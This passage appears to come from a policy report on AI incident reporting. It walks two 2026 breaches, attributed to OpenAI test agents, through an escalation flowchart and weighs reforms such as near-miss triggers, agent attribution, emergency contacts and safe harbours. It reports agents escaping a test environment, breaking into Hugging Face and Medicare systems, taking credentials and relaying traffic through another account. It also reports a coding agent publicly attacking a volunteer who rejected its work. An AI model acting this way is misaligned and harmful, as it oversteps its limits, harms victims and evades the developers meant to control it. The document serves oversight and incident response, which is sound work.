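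Some harm has no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm is always present in many countries, so an assessor using the question about borders would escalate it every week. The researchers propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. For example, a developer with a usual rate of 70 cases per 100,000 users might have to report if the rate stayed above 90 for three weeks. Regulators could compare companies this way only if the companies measured the same thing, but OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories.

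The tests led mostly to proposals for revising the framework. The researchers suggest a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases in which AI's role is unknown, and higher severity scores when the victims are children. They also found that the time windows could close too early. Investigators linked several Russian influence operations months or years after they happened, but the flowchart has no way to reopen an expired window. The scope also needs work, because the framework says it excludes no field, yet the researchers discarded a military targeting case that they rated Level 5. They suggest adding a way to refer such cases to another body.

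These walkthroughs can't show how often the flowchart would raise a false alarm, because the researchers chose ten notable incidents and no routine ones. They also designed the questions they were testing and usually knew how each incident turned out. Nobody had to decide under pressure with incomplete information, and no alerts were actually sent. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgements, and recommend exercises with policymakers and developers.

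### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, question by question

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend working out who can observe which facts at each stage of an incident. The table does this for two breaches that happened after the original tests. It covers the Hugging Face breach as of 16 July 2026, when the company announced that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose it was, and the Medicare breach as of 11 September, when Services Australia's staff opened OpenAI's email. The table shows every decision, including those after the point where an assessor could have stopped.

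| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | Medicare, 11 September | Facts missing on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI a cause? | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI's email | Whose agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| In scope? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Immediate trigger? | Arguably yes, since nobody could confirm that the developer was able to stop the agents: **escalate** | Probably not, since the agent had finished its work | Hugging Face: who the developer was. Medicare: a full account of what the agent had done |
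| Part of a pattern? | No known match | Yes, if the assessor connected it to Hugging Face | OpenAI's earlier warnings about escaping agents; the other Australian sites its models had accessed |
| Level 4 or 5? | Probably not; perhaps Level 3 | Probably not; perhaps Level 2 | Everything the agents had taken, including credentials from the Medicare server |
| Crossing borders? | Unclear | No if assessed alone; yes if grouped with Hugging Face: **escalate** | That OpenAI's test was still running on 16 July; which other services the agents had entered |
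| Irreversible effects abroad? | Unclear | No sign of any | Whether anyone else could get at the copied files |
| Serious near miss? | Probably: **alert** | Possibly: **alert** or **discard** | How close the agents had come to more sensitive systems |

The outcome for Hugging Face depends on how strictly one reads the trigger, which applies when a developer lacks a "confirmed ability" to shut down a system. OpenAI never lost that ability on a strict reading, since it could stop its agents and began to do so on 19 July, before it knew they had broken into another company. But an assessor could reasonably have escalated on 16 July based on the trigger's wording, because the developer was still unknown and nobody could confirm that it was able to shut the system down.

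In one of the ten original incidents, however, an AI coding agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the person running the agent or the model behind it, but the researchers decided that no trigger applied because the agent had stayed within its normal environment and its developer could still intervene. OpenAI's agents had left their normal environment, so the case for escalating was stronger. That case would have weakened within days, once OpenAI had identified and stopped the agents. The trigger would have been most useful when people knew least, which is a good argument for its wording.

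The Medicare breach would be an alert at most if assessed alone. If it is grouped with the Hugging Face breach, the two count as harm in two countries and should escalate. They happened 22 days apart, within the 60-day window for similar uses of AI, but the flowchart does not make clear whether the 60 days are counted from the event or from the day of the assessment. If they are counted from the assessment, the last day to group the breaches was Friday 11 September, 60 days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July. Services Australia began to validate the report the following Monday, by which time the window would have closed. An assessor could get around this by classing the breaches as the same behaviour in different models, which has a 90-day window, but a choice of label shouldn't decide whether other governments hear about a breach.

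The flowchart's questions might have been more useful than its final outcome. To answer the ones about control and patterns, someone at Services Australia would have had to call OpenAI, perhaps on 11 September instead of 22 September. This assumes that the staff reading a security inbox had the flowchart and time to use it. A card with three questions would be more realistic: is the AI still running, what else has it accessed, and who at the developer can answer the phone?

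The invented hospital case shows how the same questions could produce too many alerts. The tenfold overdose could have killed a child, and the same fault might affect hospitals in other countries, so the outcome is an alert. An alert may be right in this case, but a government could not read an international alert about every AI error that a pharmacist catches.

### Which reforms would shorten which delay

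In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for reporting laws in the EU and US states. Four could bring a first alert sooner or help it reach the right company. Lawmakers would require reports of near misses, cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, require more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. The other three, which mainly concern what happens after an alert, are independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and plans to fix failures, with follow-up and lessons for the rest of the industry.

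Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, make proposals that overlap with GovAI's on near misses and internal tests, but they put more weight on the powers of the agency that receives the report. The table combines their proposals with two others: lists of emergency contacts and a central office for receiving reports.

| Reform | Main benefit | Delay or gap | What it might have changed |
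|---|---|---|---|
| Wider triggers, including near misses and internal tests | Faster first alert | Holding time | With a 72-hour limit, notice of the Medicare breach about 26 days sooner |
| Safe harbours | Faster first alert | Holding time | Unknown, because companies don't publish how long legal advice delays a report |
| Agent attribution | Faster first alert | Attribution gap | Up to a week at Hugging Face and about three months for the German wiki |
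| Emergency contacts | Faster first alert | Pickup time | Most of the 35.5 hours that the Medicare email went unread |
| Central intake and onward sharing | Faster first alert, wider warnings | Transfer time | Most of the four to eight days before other Australian agencies heard |
| Data preservation | Better investigation | None directly | Evidence of when OpenAI first noticed the Medicare breach |
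| Independent investigations and investigative powers | Better investigation | None directly | An outside account of why OpenAI's tests continued after its staff had seen warnings |
| Plans to fix failures and share lessons | Better investigation | Detection delay in later incidents | Better monitoring at other developers |

The estimated savings are upper limits and assume people will follow the new rules. None of the reforms aimed at a faster first alert would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach. Plans to fix failures come closest to doing so, but they help only after an earlier incident has exposed the weakness.

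### Getting the first alert to the right people

**Wider triggers.** Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Candidates include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough for a report, but a report would no longer require either. Both breaches would easily qualify. They also want regulators to have limited power to revise the list, because an event that surprises people this year may be routine and well understood in two years.

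A report to a regulator may not help the victim. None of GovAI's seven recommendations would require anyone to notify a person or company harmed by an agent. Arnold and Llerena would let governments warn vulnerable companies, and they say an incident report should state how quickly the developer alerted affected parties. A direct duty to notify the victim would be simpler, and NIST, NSA and CISA already ask for victims to be notified in their voluntary guidance.

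**Agent attribution** would help most when the victim notices an attack before the developer does. A developer could attach a digital signature to its agents' web traffic, or publish the internet addresses that its test systems use, so that a victim could look up the owner. But an agent that breaks out of a test may drop the signature, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face relayed traffic through someone else's account. A plain account name, like those on the German wiki, identifies the owner even less reliably.

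As a fallback, developers could search their own records. A victim could send times, file names and internet addresses to every company capable of running such agents, and each would have to check for a match. This is practical while there are few such companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The search would fail if the attacker were running a downloaded model, which Hugging Face at first considered possible.

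**Central intake.** In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*. He called the lack of a reporting system a gap in the UK's regulation of AI and pointed to aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate incidents. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar idea. One supporter suggested that companies be required to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reporting near misses and operational failures could be voluntary.

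The Australian case shows why one office might notice more than several. OpenAI alerted two agencies on the same day, and an office that received both messages could have asked for a list of every Australian site the models had accessed. Gomez and colleagues similarly conclude from their tests that a single developer can spot incidents with the same technical cause in its own systems, but only a body with reports from several developers can reliably recognise the same behaviour across different models.

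A central office can also delay every agency that depends on it, for example if it reads its messages only once a day. A national office would need people on duty at all hours and permission to pass an alert on before anyone has established the cause. It should also accept alerts from software vendors, since many people will complain to the vendor first.

Forwarding alerts matters most when the first recipient has little power. Arnold and Llerena would have state agencies share reports with governors and legislatures as well as the federal government. Among allies, they suggest that the UK's AI Security Institute could both receive information and supply expertise. But each new recipient needs a reason to have the report, or it will just go to one more inbox.

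**Emergency contacts** are the cheapest of these reforms. Each developer and agency would keep a phone number that someone answers at all hours, a named deputy, and a secure way to send files. Under the International Health Regulations, every participating country has long had a National Focal Point that the World Health Organization must be able to reach at any time. Gomez and colleagues note that all 196 participants also report each year on 15 kinds of capacity to detect and respond to health emergencies. They recommend a similar template for AI, so that people know before an incident whether another country can cope.

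Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, goes further by proposing that developers and others exchange their if-then plans in advance. Each plan would state what event leads an organisation to act and how it makes that decision. If Services Australia and OpenAI had exchanged plans, the agency might have known that OpenAI would send a short technical email first, and OpenAI might have known that the agency would treat the email as a report of an ordinary software flaw. Mengesha also offers a plausible explanation for why such arrangements are rare, which is that everyone shares the benefits but the burden falls on whoever sets them up.

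Contacts are also useful before anyone makes an accusation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that governments use an established technical channel before publicly attributing an incident that may have a foreign connection. An attack by a runaway American test agent could look like the work of a hostile state, and a phone call might prevent a false accusation. But no contact list will include every small victim. The host of the German wiki had no emergency desk, so OpenAI would still have had to look for him.

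A contact list also goes out of date quickly. The simplest way to test one is to ring each number on a Sunday night and record how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a system or pass on a warning. A government could publish the average time and keep the phone numbers private.

### Finding out what went wrong

A first alert can be short, but an investigation needs evidence that may disappear within weeks. If a developer deletes an agent's messages or routinely overwrites its logs, nobody can later tell whether staff missed a warning. GovAI therefore wants rules on what developers must keep. For the Medicare breach, useful records would include the agent's commands, any monitoring alarms and the first internal message about the breach. Such records could also help investigators attribute an attack if a victim came forward long afterwards.

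Preserved records are of little use to a regulator that can't demand them. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event. Their questions about the Hugging Face breach included how hard it had been to escape the test environment, what pressure the instructions had put on the agents, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and what would have to change before testing resumed. OpenAI later answered some of these voluntarily. But companies that volunteer more information attract more scrutiny than those that volunteer less.

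GovAI's proposal would require an independent investigation if an incident or near miss was serious enough. Such an investigation could have covered the subjects that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded, and the investigators would not have depended on OpenAI for access.

These powers should not delay the first alert. A company can tell a victim to change its passwords before anyone agrees on who will investigate. Arnold and Llerena also warn against basing the duty to report on a company's own risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them. A company could otherwise avoid reporting by doing fewer or less thorough assessments.

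### Objections to faster and wider reporting

The usual response to concerns about overload is to sort notices into tiers. Europe's rules for banks show how to make the tiers measurable, with thresholds such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, or a financial impact above €100,000. For AI agents, a developer might call immediately if an agent has entered someone else's system, but report blocked attempts as a monthly total. Arnold and Llerena would similarly let companies combine and anonymise some reports and submit them periodically.

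Tiers are a good idea, but there is little evidence that they would control the workload. The ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues tested didn't include a typical day's minor failures, so they can't show how many of those would end up in the urgent tier. Before making the rules binding, a government could find out by asking a few developers to sort a month of past events into the tiers. If two companies put the same event in different tiers, the definitions would need more work.

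Companies also fear that an early report will become evidence against them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from liability to encourage disclosure. It also suggests developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The deposit would give a company a reason to keep reporting even when the news is embarrassing, although a few million dollars would mean little to the largest developers.

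The Institute for Security and Technology instead treats liability for severe harm as a backstop for other rules, with no blanket safe harbour. The two positions are compatible if the protection is narrow. A law could stop a prosecutor from using the first notice as evidence but still allow a case based on the company's logs or the victim's losses. Aviation's protection for pilots is similarly limited and does not cover crimes or accidents.

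GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported several incidents despite the legal risk, and outsiders don't know how many others their lawyers held back. A safe harbour in one country also may not help in another. An American one would not have protected OpenAI from prosecution in Australia, so a nervous legal department might still have delayed the Medicare email.

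Leaks are a more practical problem, because a report may describe a working attack or a valuable piece of technology. The usual answer is to share such reports in confidence, and Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on confidentiality for this reason. But confidentiality becomes harder to maintain as more agencies receive the report. Sending different details to different recipients would partly solve this. The victim needs to know what the agent accessed or changed and which passwords to cancel, while only the developer and a few specialists need to know how the agent escaped.

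Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment rather than the public from an attack. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* sensibly recommends tying secrecy to a specific risk and reviewing it later. A large collection of AI incident reports would be an attractive target for hackers, and there is little evidence yet on whether a government office could keep it safe.

Finally, an early report may be wrong. Reporters can send a short notice first and correct it later, as the EU AI Act allows and Arnold and Llerena recommend. OpenAI's email about Medicare was wrong about whether the agent had accessed credentials, but it included enough information for Services Australia to fix the flaw.

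Such a notice could fit on half a page: what happened and when, whether the system is still running, who may be affected, what is still unknown, whom to call and when the next update will come. Recipients must treat the uncertain parts as uncertain, which is the least tested part of the proposal. A simple exercise could test this by giving an agency a deliberately incomplete notice, sending a correction the next day, and checking whether the correction reached everyone who had acted on the original.
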